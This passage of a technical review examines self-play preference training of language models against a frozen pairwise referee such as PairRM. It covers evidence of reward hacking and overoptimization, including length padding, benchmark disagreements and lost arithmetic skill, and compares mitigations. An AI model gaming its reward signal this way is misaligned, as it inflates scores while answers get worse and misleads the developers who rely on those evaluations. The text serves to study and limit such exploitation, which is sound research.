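$$\mathrm{gap}_H(\pi) \le \mathrm{gap}_P(\pi) + 2\varepsilon$$

The referee's errors therefore add at most $2\varepsilon$ to the gap. In the padded example $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.6, and the true gap is 0.4. No smaller multiple of $\varepsilon$ would work in general. If $d$ ties with every alternative under the referee, but people prefer each alternative to $d$ with probability $0.5 + \varepsilon$, then always answering $d$ has a gap of zero under the referee and exactly $2\varepsilon$ under people's preferences.

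A small error in the referee can still change the policy completely. A policy may concentrate on responses whose lead is too small to distinguish from noise, which Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) call the *fragile consensus* problem in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. Suppose the referee gives $d$ a probability of 0.51 against each alternative and the human figure is 0.49. The referee's equilibrium is then all $d$ and the human equilibrium contains none, yet the human gap of the all-$d$ policy is only 0.02. The bound limits how much small errors can reduce the win rate, but not how much they can change the policy's behavior.

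A larger problem is that $\varepsilon$ is unknown. The bound uses the largest error over all possible pairs, but a test set only gives the average error over the pairs it contains. At the start of the padded example, only about 2% of the pairs that the policy generates match $d$ against another response, so a test on the policy's pairs would show the referee agreeing with the human majority on nearly all of them. Once $d$ makes up half of the policy's responses, the referee is wrong on half of the pairs, even though its weights haven't changed.

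*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines the *reward-model generalization gap* as the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimized policy's responses. The training data constrain the referee only on responses similar to those they contain. On other responses, the referee extrapolates from whatever features predicted preference in the data, which may include length. Self-play makes this worse because it selects for responses the referee rates highly, and some high ratings of unfamiliar responses are errors.

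Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, raise the same concern about PairRM, which may be wrong on unfamiliar responses because of estimation error or limited capacity. In the "hi!" example from its model card, PairRM gives "hi!" a probability of 0.87 of being preferred to the obscene dismissal. If practically everyone prefers "hi!", that probability is off by about 0.13, so $\varepsilon$ is at least about 0.13 and the bound can't exclude an extra gap of 0.26.

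### When PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo disagree

The best evidence of exploitation in an actual training run comes from a baseline in the SPPO paper. Wu and colleagues used PairRM to compare their SPPO, iterative DPO and iterative IPO policies for Mistral 7B. For all three methods, PairRM rated each round's policy above those from earlier rounds. It rated SPPO's policy above IPO's after each of the first two rounds, but below it after the third.

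When GPT-4 Turbo judged IPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, however, the policy's length-controlled (LC) win rate fell from 23.78% to 21.08% and then 20.06%, while its answers grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. After the third round, SPPO led IPO by 8.5 points on both LC and raw win rate. Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited a bias in PairRM towards longer answers.

The reversal between IPO and SPPO is hard to attribute to noise or to the length adjustment, because the lead is large and equally clear in the raw scores. The decline within the IPO run is less certain because it appears only after correction for length. The raw win rate rose from 20.77% after the first round to 22.47% after the third. Because GPT-4 Turbo is not a human judge, the disagreement alone doesn't establish which model was closer to human opinion.

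Iterative DPO shows a weaker version of the same pattern. PairRM ranked the third-round policy above the second, but the LC win rate fell by about two points, not much more than the sampling error. Length can't explain why DPO did so much worse than SPPO, since their final policies averaged 2,189 and 2,163 characters. DPO's last-round gain under PairRM probably came from more than extra length.

SPPO passes this test over three rounds, because its scores from PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo rose together. Wu and colleagues credit the multiplicative-weights update with more robust regularization. The three methods used the same referee and prompts, so the comparison suggests that a frozen referee's errors do more harm with some losses than with others. It doesn't show that SPPO would stay unaffected in a longer run. Tang and colleagues report that in their experiments SPPO's LC win rate degrades from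 the third iteration, which they attribute to overoptimization.

In the Nash-MD experiments, the self-play policy similarly lost its large lead over RLHF when PaLM 2 replaced the training referee as judge, though differences in training could also explain that.

### Longer answers

Answers became longer in almost every run, but by very different amounts. The table gives average lengths in characters on AlpacaEval 2.0. The SPPO, DPO and IPO runs come from Wu and colleagues, and the DNO-Prct runs from Tsai and colleagues, who used an older version of Mistral 7B.

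| Starting policy and method | Referee | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SPPO | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| Mistral, iterative DPO | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| Mistral, iterative IPO | PairRM | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
| Llama 3, SPPO | PairRM | 1,899 | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 |
| Llama 3.1, DNO-Prct | GPT-4o | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
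| Mistral, DNO-Prct | GPT-4o | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |
| Mistral, DNO-Prct | Mistral Large | 1,375 | 8,264 | 5,365 | 7,699 |
| Mistral after supervised fine-tuning, DNO-Prct | GPT-4o | 1,804 | 2,078 | 1,768 | 2,030 |

Tsai and colleagues write that length growth "alone does not demonstrate reward hacking", but is the pattern reward hacking would produce. Growth to more than five times the original length is hard to justify, even though longer answers may be more informative and some questions deserve them. It is especially hard to justify because the Mistral policy's raw win rate against the older GPT-4 fell from 40.17% to 37.85% as its answers grew from 5,365 to 7,506 characters.

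The referee may not have caused even this extreme case. When the same base model was given supervised fine-tuning first, its outputs grew little in length over three rounds of training against the same referee, and its LC win rate against GPT-4o still rose from about 5% to 12.58%. Changing the starting checkpoint thus almost eliminated the growth in length, which switching the referee to Mistral Large had failed to do.

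Some of the extra length may also come from a fault in generation. After the second round, the Mistral policy's answers averaged 2,951 characters on the training prompts but 5,365 on AlpacaEval, where Tsai and colleagues sampled at a temperature close to zero. The temperature, the different prompts, or both could explain the gap. For Llama, about 5% of the final answers reached or nearly reached the limit of 4,096 tokens, which pulled the mean up to 3,786 characters, while the median was 2,796. These runaway answers are a defect, but the referee can't have rewarded them directly if it was never given answers of that length during training.

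Another possible cause is DPO's loss. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that a policy can widen the gap between winner and loser by lengthening its output. A slight excess of long responses among the winners could then grow much larger.

The original DNO experiments support that explanation to some extent. Rosset and colleagues counted the words in the policy's responses to the training prompts. The average jumped from 162 before training to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361 after the second. They suspect reward hacking and say the spike wasted computation on a spurious signal. But GPT-4 Turbo's average score for the responses rose from 3.46 to 4.61 and then 5.25 out of 6. The score rose in the second round even though the responses got shorter, so the referee can't simply have rewarded length. Sampling new responses each round has an advantage even when the referee is frozen, because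 once the policy produced very long responses, the next round's comparisons could penalize them.

The later gains are easier to separate from length in the larger DNO run. Its answers on AlpacaEval grew from 1,174 to 2,795 characters in the first round, when the raw win rate rose by 3.7 points but the LC win rate fell by 1.8. Over the next five rounds, length stayed between 2,539 and 3,033 characters while the LC win rate rose by 24 points. Added length can't explain these later gains, though it may explain the raw gain in the first round.

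Rosset and colleagues also saw GPT-4 Turbo's average score for the teacher's responses fall from 4.99 to 4.62 and then 4.59, although the teacher had written all of them in advance. They could not explain the drop and don't know whether it is a harmless artifact or a symptom of a deeper problem. In the replication, GPT-4o's average score for its own responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over Llama's three rounds. Good responses from the policy may make the teacher's look worse, or the policy's longer responses may make the teacher's seem incomplete. Each round used different prompts, so harder prompts could also have lowered the scores.

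### Arithmetic and other skills

GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, so scores on it don't depend on a judge's preferences. In the DNO experiments, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 63.5% before training to 57.2%, 56.2% and 54.2% over the three rounds. The test set has about 1,300 problems, so a nine-point decline is well outside the sampling error.

This is a loss of skill, but results from SPIN are evidence against blaming the referee. Rosset and colleagues' version of SPIN, which has no referee, reduced GSM8K accuracy even further, to 44.8%. Training on contrasting pairs of chat responses can evidently damage arithmetic even when there are no referee errors for the policy to exploit.

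The Mistral runs against PairRM point the same way. Untrained, the model solved 41.93% of the problems:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 40.33% | 39.95% | 32.30% |
| Iterative IPO | 43.75% | 39.20% | 37.45% |
| SPPO | 43.82% | 44.35% | 42.68% |

All three methods learned from the same frozen referee, but their accuracy after three rounds differed by ten points. With SPPO, Llama 3 8B's accuracy barely changed, from 75.89% before training to 74.91% after. The loss function or its settings seem to matter more here than the referee.

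GSM8K is one of six tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and results on the others are more favorable. For DNO, the average over all six rose from 65.2% to 67.5%, mainly because TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 48.9% to 60.6%. SPPO's average for Mistral rose from 65.74 to 66.75 after two rounds, then fell to 66.40 after the third. DPO and IPO ended with averages below the untrained model's. Wu and colleagues attribute the declines to the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that sometimes accompanies preference training. Because the average can rise while arithmetic gets worse, it is useful to look at each test separately.

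The larger DNO run gives a stronger hint of exploitation, because its scores on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of chat quality, moved in opposite directions. GPT-4 Turbo was both the training referee and the AlpacaEval judge, while GPT-4 judged MT-Bench.

| Score | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.88 | 6.53 | 7.42 | 7.21 | 7.24 | 6.75 | 6.97 |

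Between the second and fifth rounds, the average MT-Bench score over 160 graded answers fell by 0.67, while the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval more than doubled. After six rounds, the policy scored only 0.09 above its starting point on MT-Bench and below the finished Orca-2.5, which scored 7.13 without any preference training.

These scores could come from a policy that had learned to score well with one particular judge, or from one that had improved at the instructions typical of AlpacaEval and become worse at other tasks. MT-Bench scores fell on both the opening questions and the follow-ups, but more on the follow-ups, from 7.23 to 6.39. The larger drop would also fit a specific weakness in longer conversations. AlpacaEval's larger number of prompts doesn't show which explanation is right, because extra prompts don't reduce a bias that its judge shares with the referee.

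### What best-of-16 selection can show

Wu and colleagues argue directly that SPPO did not over-optimize against PairRM. They had each policy write 16 answers to every AlpacaEval prompt, let PairRM choose the best one, and submitted only that answer. If the policy had learned to exploit PairRM's errors, one might expect PairRM's choices to stop improving the answers. They still improved them:

| Mistral policy | LC win rate, one answer | LC win rate, best of 16 | Gain | Average length, one answer | Average length, best of 16 |
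|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.11% | 22.45% | 5.34 | 1,676 | 1,529 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 28.71% | 3.92 | 1,855 | 1,901 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 31.23% | 4.34 | 2,019 | 2,035 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 32.13% | 3.60 | 2,163 | 2,174 |
| Snorkel's iterative DPO | 26.39% | 29.97% | 3.58 | 2,736 | 2,616 |

The result shows that PairRM could still distinguish better from worse answers produced by SPPO's final policy, at least by GPT-4 Turbo's ratings. The selected answers were hardly longer, so length doesn't explain the gain.

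However, selection can only reveal errors on features that vary between the 16 answers. If training has taught the policy to pad every answer, all 16 candidates are padded and PairRM has to choose on other grounds. If it chooses well, best-of-16 still brings a gain, even though padding has made every answer worse. In the example with $d$, the test would detect the problem while the policy still mixed $d$ with other responses, because the referee would pick $d$ and people would object, but selection would have no effect once the policy always answered $d$.

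The Snorkel row suggests that this limitation matters in practice. Snorkel's policy writes answers 26% longer than SPPO's, and Wu and colleagues present such lengthening as a weakness of DPO. Yet Snorkel's policy gains 3.58 points from selection, about the same as SPPO's. Either neither policy exploits PairRM, or the test can't distinguish between them.

The answer lengths also complicate the explanation for IPO's behavior. If PairRM had a general bias towards long answers, the answers it chose should be longer than average. Those it chose from the untrained model were 9% shorter than that model's ordinary answers, and those from Snorkel's policy were 4% shorter. Different sampling settings could account for part of this, but the figures don't suggest a general bias towards length. Perhaps PairRM favors longer answers only among certain kinds of response, or IPO's loss amplified a slight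 bias.

### Overoptimization curves

Wu and colleagues take the term "over-optimization" from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. In that study, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment and labeled the training data for smaller reward models. Policies then maximized the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $D$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a simple formula fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning:

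$$R_{\text{gold}}(D) = D\,(\alpha - \beta \ln D)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty $\beta$ in the policy's objective. The gold score peaks at $D = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The peak was later and higher with larger reward models.

On such a curve, best-of-16 selection is a small step. Choosing the best of $n$ samples moves the distribution by a KL divergence of about $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.84 for 16 samples. A gain from that step suggests that the policy has not passed the peak in the direction of the step, but it doesn't show how far away the peak is or whether training has already reduced quality in some other respect.

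The curves come from scores for individual responses, so they don't transfer directly to a pairwise referee, whose preference depends on the opposing response. But the mechanism doesn't require a scalar score, as the padded example shows, and PairRM is much smaller than the policies it trained. SPPO, with only three rounds of light training, may have stopped on the rising part of the curve.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used the same kind of simulation over several rounds. Overoptimization diminished from one round to the next, although the improvement began to level off after three rounds. In that study, however, the reward model came closer to the gold standard between rounds. A frozen referee can't do this, so the result doesn't show that overoptimization would also diminish in self-play against one.

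### Longer runs and other judges

Exploitation is more likely to show after many rounds, but most published runs are short. *COMAL* (2024) reports much longer runs of an algorithm, also called COMAL, that repeatedly moves the reference policy. It trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, for up to 42 rounds, or seven passes through the UltraFeedback prompts. The frozen referee was Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, a pairwise preference model with more than five times as many parameters as the policy.

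Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, but after one pass it fell behind the other methods as its answers quickly got longer. INPO did better until its win rate began to decline after five passes. COMAL's own method kept improving until the sixth pass.

The same model served as referee and evaluator to keep the experiment controlled. The declines are therefore not exploitation, because the policies got worse by the standard they were trained on. For INPO, *COMAL* suggests convergence or overfitting as the cause. Overfitting to the prompts is plausible, since training reused the UltraFeedback prompts while the evaluation used those from AlpacaEval. In the IPO run, answers grew longer while the policy did worse according to its own referee, so a policy can become long-winded without scoring better.

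Under the same design, a policy that had learned to exploit the OffsetBias model would appear to have improved, so COMAL's gains up to the sixth pass could in principle come partly from such exploitation. Detecting it would require a second judge at each checkpoint.

Tang and colleagues do use a second model. Besides the usual benchmarks, they score responses with ArmoRM, a separate reward model that rates qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. Policies trained with an added penalty for moving away from the starting model scored higher than SPPO's on both ArmoRM and the benchmarks. This is indirect evidence that some of SPPO's movement away from the starting model under PairRM was unhelpful, since restricting that movement raised scores from models that played no part in training. The evidence is not conclusive, because Tang and colleagues tuned the penalties, and a well-tuned penalty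 can help optimization for other reasons. ArmoRM is also a learned model, and its errors may overlap with PairRM's.

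## Limiting exploitation while the referee stays frozen

A developer who keeps the referee frozen can't correct its errors, but can limit how much the policy learns from them. The earlier example with the padded response $d$ is a useful test of each method. The referee prefers $d$ to $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probability 0.6, while people prefer it with probability only 0.3, so self-play leads to the wrong answer.

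### Anchoring the policy to its starting point

A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting policy changes the equilibrium. If one response's win rate is $\Delta$ higher than another's, the equilibrium odds between them are the starting policy's odds multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. In the example, $d$ always leads by 0.1 and starts with a probability of 1%, so its equilibrium odds are $e^{0.1/\beta}/99$.

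| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of $d$ at equilibrium | Duality gap under people's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.011 |
| 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.028 |
| 0.02 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 0.398 |

Without a penalty, exact updates at $\eta = 1$ pass through the same policies after $1/\beta$ rounds, so the penalty works much like stopping early. It would hold back a better response just as strongly as one the referee favors by mistake, if both had the same lead. Anchoring therefore helps only if the referee is more accurate near the starting policy, or if its errors produce smaller leads than real improvements do.

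Horwitz and colleagues prove that, without their risk adjustment, an error of size $\varepsilon$ in the win rates moves the equilibrium's log-probabilities by at most $\varepsilon/\beta$. An error of 0.05 can change a response's odds by a factor of about 150 at $\beta = 0.01$, but by a factor of at most 1.6 at $\beta = 0.1$.

SPPO has no such anchor, because its loss compares each policy only with the previous one. Tang and colleagues add the anchor in RSPO:

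$$\ell_{\mathrm{RSPO}} = \ell_{\mathrm{SPPO}} + \lambda\, R(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model and $R$ can be any of several penalties. Reverse KL, the usual penalty, discourages responses that the starting model would rarely give. Forward KL averages over the starting model's responses and discourages the policy from dropping them. With a suitable penalty and exact on-policy updates, the last policy converges to the regularized equilibrium. Forward KL alone doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, but combining it with enough reverse KL does.

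All the policies below trained for three rounds against PairRM. The win rates are length-controlled (LC) scores on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Policy | Penalty | LC win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None (SPPO) | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| Mistral 7B | Forward and reverse KL | 35.44% | 2,286 |
| Llama 3 8B | None (SPPO) | 38.77% | 2,066 |
| Llama 3 8B | Forward KL | 36.64% | 1,948 |
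| Llama 3 8B | Reverse KL | 43.66% | 2,504 |
| Llama 3 8B | Forward and reverse KL | 41.84% | 2,465 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None (SPPO) | 50.54% | 2,471 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Reverse KL | 51.83% | 2,443 |

Mistral reached 34.21% with reverse KL alone, so reverse KL accounts for most of the gain. Plain SPPO did not reach that level even when Tang and colleagues ran it for nine rounds. Its LC win rate peaked at 29.17% in the third round and ended at 24.47%, while answers grew from 1,802 to 3,402 characters. The raw win rate rose until the sixth round and then also fell. There were only three sets of prompts, so the nine rounds presumably reused each set, and overfitting may have contributed to the decline.

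Several of Tang and colleagues' results fit poorly with their suggestion that the penalty works by limiting the damage from PairRM's errors. If the main damage were a drift towards long answers, the penalty should shorten them, but reverse KL made Llama's answers 21% longer than SPPO's. For Mistral, strengthening the reverse-KL penalty also increased length. The regularized Mistral policy also had a 57% win rate over SPPO's on held-out prompts, as judged by PairRM. A penalty that prevented exploitation would be expected to lower PairRM's score while raising the outside judge's, but both rose, which better optimization would explain more simply.

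The evidence from ArmoRM, the separate reward model, is also weak. Only two of the six penalty settings scored above SPPO, and the better one scored 0.719 to SPPO's 0.716.

It also isn't obvious how the penalty adds seven points, because it seems weak compared with SPPO's loss. If the runs kept SPPO's step size of $\eta = 1000$, the target for a clear winner is a rise of 400 in log-probability. After a rise of 20 in the first round, SPPO's squared error pulls the log-probability up with a strength of $2(400 - 20) = 760$, while a reverse-KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ pulls it back with a strength of 20. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since Tang and colleagues chose the combination for Mistral after seeing how each penalty affected win rate and length on AlpacaEval. Lowering the forward-KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 cut the LC win rate to 32.24%.

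Reverse KL did make the policy's answers more varied. Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between several answers to the same prompt, fell from 0.758 with SPPO to 0.691 with reverse KL. Variety matters in a preference game because the equilibrium may be a mixture of different answers.

To show why anchoring can help, Tang and colleagues construct a small game in which the starting point and the flawed equilibrium lie on opposite sides of the true one, so a policy that stops partway does better by construction. In the example with $d$, every step away from the starting policy makes things worse for people, so the best penalty would prevent any training. A developer can't use the referee's verdicts to tell which situation applies.

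### Correcting the training signal

When a developer knows what kind of error to expect, a targeted correction is possible. For length, the simplest is to subtract a penalty inside the logistic function that turns the referee's score $s$ into a probability:

$$P'(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s(y,y') - \alpha\,(|y| - |y'|)\big)$$

If swapping the responses reverses the sign of $s$, it also reverses the sign of the whole expression, so the game stays constant-sum. The corrected referee is another frozen referee, and the convergence theorems apply to it.

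Suppose $d$ is 1,000 characters longer than the other responses. The referee's probability of 0.6 corresponds to a score of 0.41, and people's probability of 0.3 corresponds to a score of −0.85, so an exact correction would subtract 1.25. Subtracting half of that lowers the referee's probability to 0.45, so $d$ loses to each alternative and disappears from the equilibrium. A rough correction can therefore be enough, but the same penalty would also eliminate an equally long response that people do prefer with probability 0.6. The penalty relies on extra length having the same effect on the referee's error everywhere, which is unlikely when some questions need long answers.

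A developer can instead train only on pairs of similar length, so that the winners are no longer systematically longer. This method requires no estimate of the bias, but it discards data. It also stops working once all the policy's responses are padded, because the remaining pairs contain no short responses to learn from.

SimPO corrects for length in the loss by using each response's average log-likelihood per token, which reduces the advantage of long responses. Tang and colleagues list an LC win rate of 32.1% for a SimPO-trained Mistral policy, with answers of 2,193 characters. SPPO's policy scored lower, at 28.53%, but its answers were almost the same length. The two policies differed in more than how they handled length, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of SimPO's correction.

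*S-SPPO* targets overconfidence about similar responses. PairRM sometimes declares a clear winner between two responses that mean almost the same thing, and SPPO then trains the policy to separate them sharply. The method measures the similarity $S$ of the winner and loser with a small text encoder, on a scale from 0 to 1, and shrinks both estimated win rates towards one half:

$$\hat P_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - S)\left(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

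If $S = 0.9$, a win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.54, and at $\eta = 1000$ the target falls from 400 to 40. A second term in the loss pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two responses, so they don't merge when many targets are close to zero.

Applying the shrinking to each pair separately keeps the game constant-sum, because the similarity between two responses doesn't depend on their order. SPPO's theorem then also holds for the adjusted game. But the actual training applies the similarity between one winner and one loser to win rates averaged over five samples, which the proof doesn't cover.

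The adjusted game can also have a different equilibrium. Suppose $a$ and $b$ in the 0.8 cycle have a similarity of 0.5 and the other pairs have none. Then $a$ beats $b$ with probability 0.65, and the equilibrium shifts from one third each to 0.4 for $a$, 0.4 for $b$ and 0.2 for $c$. If people really preferred $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.8, this new equilibrium policy would have a duality gap of 0.12. The correction assumes that responses with similar meaning have similar quality, which is false when changing one minus sign makes a solution wrong. *S-SPPO* acknowledges this problem for mathematics and code.

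Shrinking can weaken the referee's preference between two responses but cannot reverse it. If $d$ has a similarity of 0.8 to every alternative, its lead falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and training needs five times as many updates to reach the equilibrium, which is still to always answer $d$.

After three rounds, with the same judge setting for both methods, Llama's LC win rate was 47.46% with S-SPPO and 44.79% with SPPO, and Mistral's was 36.13% and 34.90%. These gains are modest compared with the sampling error, which is up to 1.8 points in each score. Llama's raw win rate improved more (52.19% against 46.84%), but its answers were also longer (2,287 characters against 2,128). Llama also scored higher with S-SPPO than with SPPO on MT-Bench (8.22 against 7.93) and Arena-Hard (31.5% against 29.8%).

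In an ablation on Llama, shrinking the targets alone scores 46.16% and the representation term alone scores 45.20%. The baseline with neither has exactly the same scores as the released SPPO policy, so it apparently wasn't a new run in the same code. Differences in training could therefore explain part of the gain. S-SPPO also chose each round's checkpoint by its win rate under PairRM, the referee whose errors the method was meant to reduce.

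### Planning for an error of unknown direction

Ahmed and colleagues don't try to identify the referee's errors. They train the policy for the worst case over all preference functions close to the referee's:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\pi'}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}}\; P_p(\pi \succ \pi'), \qquad \mathcal{U} = \Big\{p : \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{KL}(p_{ij} \,\|\, \hat p_{ij}) \le \rho \Big\}$$

The full objective also contains the usual KL penalties on the two policies. Here $\hat p_{ij}$ is the referee's probability that response $i$ beats response $j$, and the divergence treats each comparison as a coin flip. An adversary can change these probabilities by a total divergence of at most $\rho$, concentrating the changes on whichever comparisons hurt the policy most. If people's true preferences lie in $\mathcal{U}$, the policy's win rate under those preferences is at least its worst-case win rate.

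Moving a single probability from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as a change of 0.184. If that is the limit on the adversary's total change and there is no KL penalty, a policy that always answers $d$ can guarantee a win rate of only 0.30. A policy that never answers $d$ and mixes the others equally guarantees 0.23, because the referee already favors $d$ and the adversary can increase $d$'s advantage. Giving $d$ half the probability and dividing the rest equally guarantees 0.37. Robust training therefore mixes answers, which forces the adversary to spread its changes over more probabilities.

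Hedging limits the loss but does not remove the error. Under people's preferences, the policy with half its probability on $d$ has a gap of 0.2. The set also excludes those preferences, because matching them would require changing all three comparisons with $d$, a change of 0.551. Ahmed and colleagues suggest choosing $\rho$ by expert judgment or from statistical bounds on the comparison data. Such bounds cover random noise in the labels, but not a bias that all the labels share.

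The worst-case problem is hard to solve exactly, so the algorithm works on a substitute game with four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference function and a multiplier $\gamma$ that sets the penalty for departing from the referee. The value of the substitute game is at most the guaranteed value, apart from a small error caused by keeping probabilities away from 0 and 1. The average policy's duality gap in the substitute game shrinks at a rate of $O(1/\sqrt{T})$.

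The substitute problem differs from the original by at most $\rho\gamma_{\min}$, where $\gamma_{\min}$ is the smallest value allowed for $\gamma$. The convergence analysis requires $\beta\gamma_{\min} \ge 1/4$, so this bound can't be smaller than $\rho/(4\beta)$. With $\rho = 0.184$ and the $\beta = 0.008$ used for Nash-MD's summaries, the bound is at least 5.75, which is too large to constrain a win rate between 0 and 1. Ahmed and colleagues give a further condition under which the two problems are equivalent. Without it, the bound is useful only for small uncertainty sets or strong KL penalties.

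The robust policy had a better worst-case value than Nash-MD on every prompt in small tabular games. It also won under most of the altered preference functions when reranking film-review continuations. On Reddit summaries, outside language-model judges preferred it in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues report comparable performance under the original preferences and say the experiments illustrate the guarantee but don't verify it.

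Horwitz and colleagues instead change how the objective scores a response, replacing its average win probability against the opponent's responses with a risk measure that gives more weight to those it does badly against. One such measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose one response has an even chance against every opposing response, while another wins with probability 0.9 against half of them and 0.1 against the rest. Both have an average win probability of 0.5, but with $\alpha = 0.25$ the CVaR is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Entropic risk has a similar effect but uses all outcomes, giving exponentially more weight to worse ones.

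Horwitz and colleagues prove that using a risk measure preserves the form of symmetry that lets one policy play both sides in self-play, even though risk measures are nonlinear and might be expected to break it. If the risk measure's distortion is small enough compared with the KL penalty, the equilibrium is unique and the last policy converges to it.

In this form, the method guards against bad matchups but not against mistaken verdicts. It would speed up the exploitation of $d$, because $a$ does badly against $c$ while the referee consistently favors $d$. At the starting policy, CVaR over the worst third of opponents gives $d$ about 0.60 and $a$ about 0.20, so $d$'s lead over $a$ grows from 0.1 to 0.4. The framework also allows risk over groups of annotators, which would come closer to addressing referee error if a developer had separate preference data for each group.

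Their experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for both helpfulness and harm. A response won only if a language model preferred it and a separate cost model rated it safer. On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts, the win rate rose from 27.1% for risk-neutral online IPO to 37.1% with the stronger entropic risk setting. The size of this gain is very uncertain because the reported spreads were 12.3 and 9.5 points and the worst eighth contains only about 12 prompts. On the worst quarter, the same setting gained an average of 5.0 points across four groups of prompts, while the other four risk-trained policies gained 0.2 to 2.0.

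### Choosing a better frozen referee

A more accurate referee reduces the error at its source, and developers can choose one before training without giving up a fixed game. A general preference model is built to represent cycles. One design gives each response a vector with two components, $v = (v_1, v_2)$, and scores a pair as

$$s(y,y') = v_1 v'_2 - v_2 v'_1, \qquad P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s(y,y')\big)$$

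Swapping the responses exactly reverses the sign of the score, which PairRM's architecture doesn't guarantee. Three vectors of length 1.27 at angles of 120 degrees reproduce the 0.8 cycle. If every response instead has the vector $(r, 1)$, the score is $r - r'$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Comparing $K$ responses takes $K$ passes through the network, one per response, and a little arithmetic, whereas PairRM needs a pass for each pair. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a general preference model based on this idea, which uses vectors with more dimensions to represent more complicated patterns.

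A general preference model can represent cycles, but its verdicts can still be wrong. Response $d$ beats every alternative without any cycle, so the model can learn the same bias from the same data.

Tang and colleagues tested GPM-8B, a general preference model with 8 billion parameters, as a frozen referee for Llama. SPPO with this referee performed about as well as RSPO with the much smaller PairRM. RSPO with PairRM had beaten SPPO with PairRM by 4.9 LC points, so the larger referee seems to have helped SPPO by a similar amount. The test doesn't separate the benefit of modeling preference cycles from that of a larger network, though Munos and colleagues' pairwise models gained little accuracy from growing beyond 3 billion parameters. *S-SPPO* argues that very large referees take too much compute for self-play because each prompt requires many comparisons.

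An ensemble averages the verdicts of several referees. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the average of four equally noisy referees has half the random error of one. The average is constant-sum if each referee is. It can also represent cycles when its members can't, because three scoring models with different rankings can produce Condorcet's paradox. But if every member was trained on comparisons that favor length, they may all give $d$ about 0.6, and then the average will too.

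Disagreement within the ensemble could be a sign that the policy is producing responses unlike those in the ensemble's training data. A cautious developer might then score each response by the lowest win probability that any member assigns it. But the two sides' probabilities can then add up to less than one, so theorems for constant-sum games no longer apply directly. Letting an adversary choose one member for the whole game avoids this inconsistency and resembles the robust objective, with the ensemble as the uncertainty set.

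### Freezing or retraining

The main theoretical advantage of freezing the referee is that every round belongs to the same game, as the convergence proofs require. Freezing also makes measurements repeatable. A developer can run the same referee again on an old policy, so a difference between the third and sixth rounds reflects the policies and not a change in the standard. Freezing also keeps the work per round small. According to *S-SPPO*, a full round for Llama takes about 66 minutes on eight GPUs and needs no new human labels.

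Retraining the referee can correct errors that the other methods leave in place. Anchoring, shrinking and hedging reduce the influence of $d$, but the referee still prefers it. A length penalty can reverse that preference, but only because the developer already suspects that the referee favors length. New human comparisons can expose errors that nobody expected.

Those comparisons are most useful when they come from the current policy. About 25 human verdicts on $d$ against other responses would distinguish a true probability of 0.3 from an even chance with reasonable confidence. At the start of training, only about 2% of the policy's pairs compare $d$ with another response, so a developer would have to label around 1,260 random pairs to get 25 such verdicts. Once $d$ makes up half of the responses, 50 pairs are enough. A dataset collected before training can't provide this advantage, because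 the policy hasn't yet produced the responses that need labels.

Each update to the referee starts a new game, so win rates from before and after the update aren't comparable. Developers could freeze the referee for several rounds, retrain it on human judgments of the newest responses, and freeze it again. The theorems would apply within each phase, and developers could use an unchanged copy of the first referee to compare results across phases. If another language model supplied the new labels, the referee would learn that model's biases.

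The closest evidence favors retraining the referee. Swamy and colleagues' robot-control baseline got worse with a frozen reward model, and in the simulation of iterated RLHF, overoptimization diminished as the reward model improved. Neither result settles the question for pairwise referees in self-play. The RSPO and S-SPPO runs can't settle it either, because both kept PairRM frozen. A direct test would run the same self-play algorithm twice from the same starting policy, retrain the referee in only one run, and have people compare the resulting policies.
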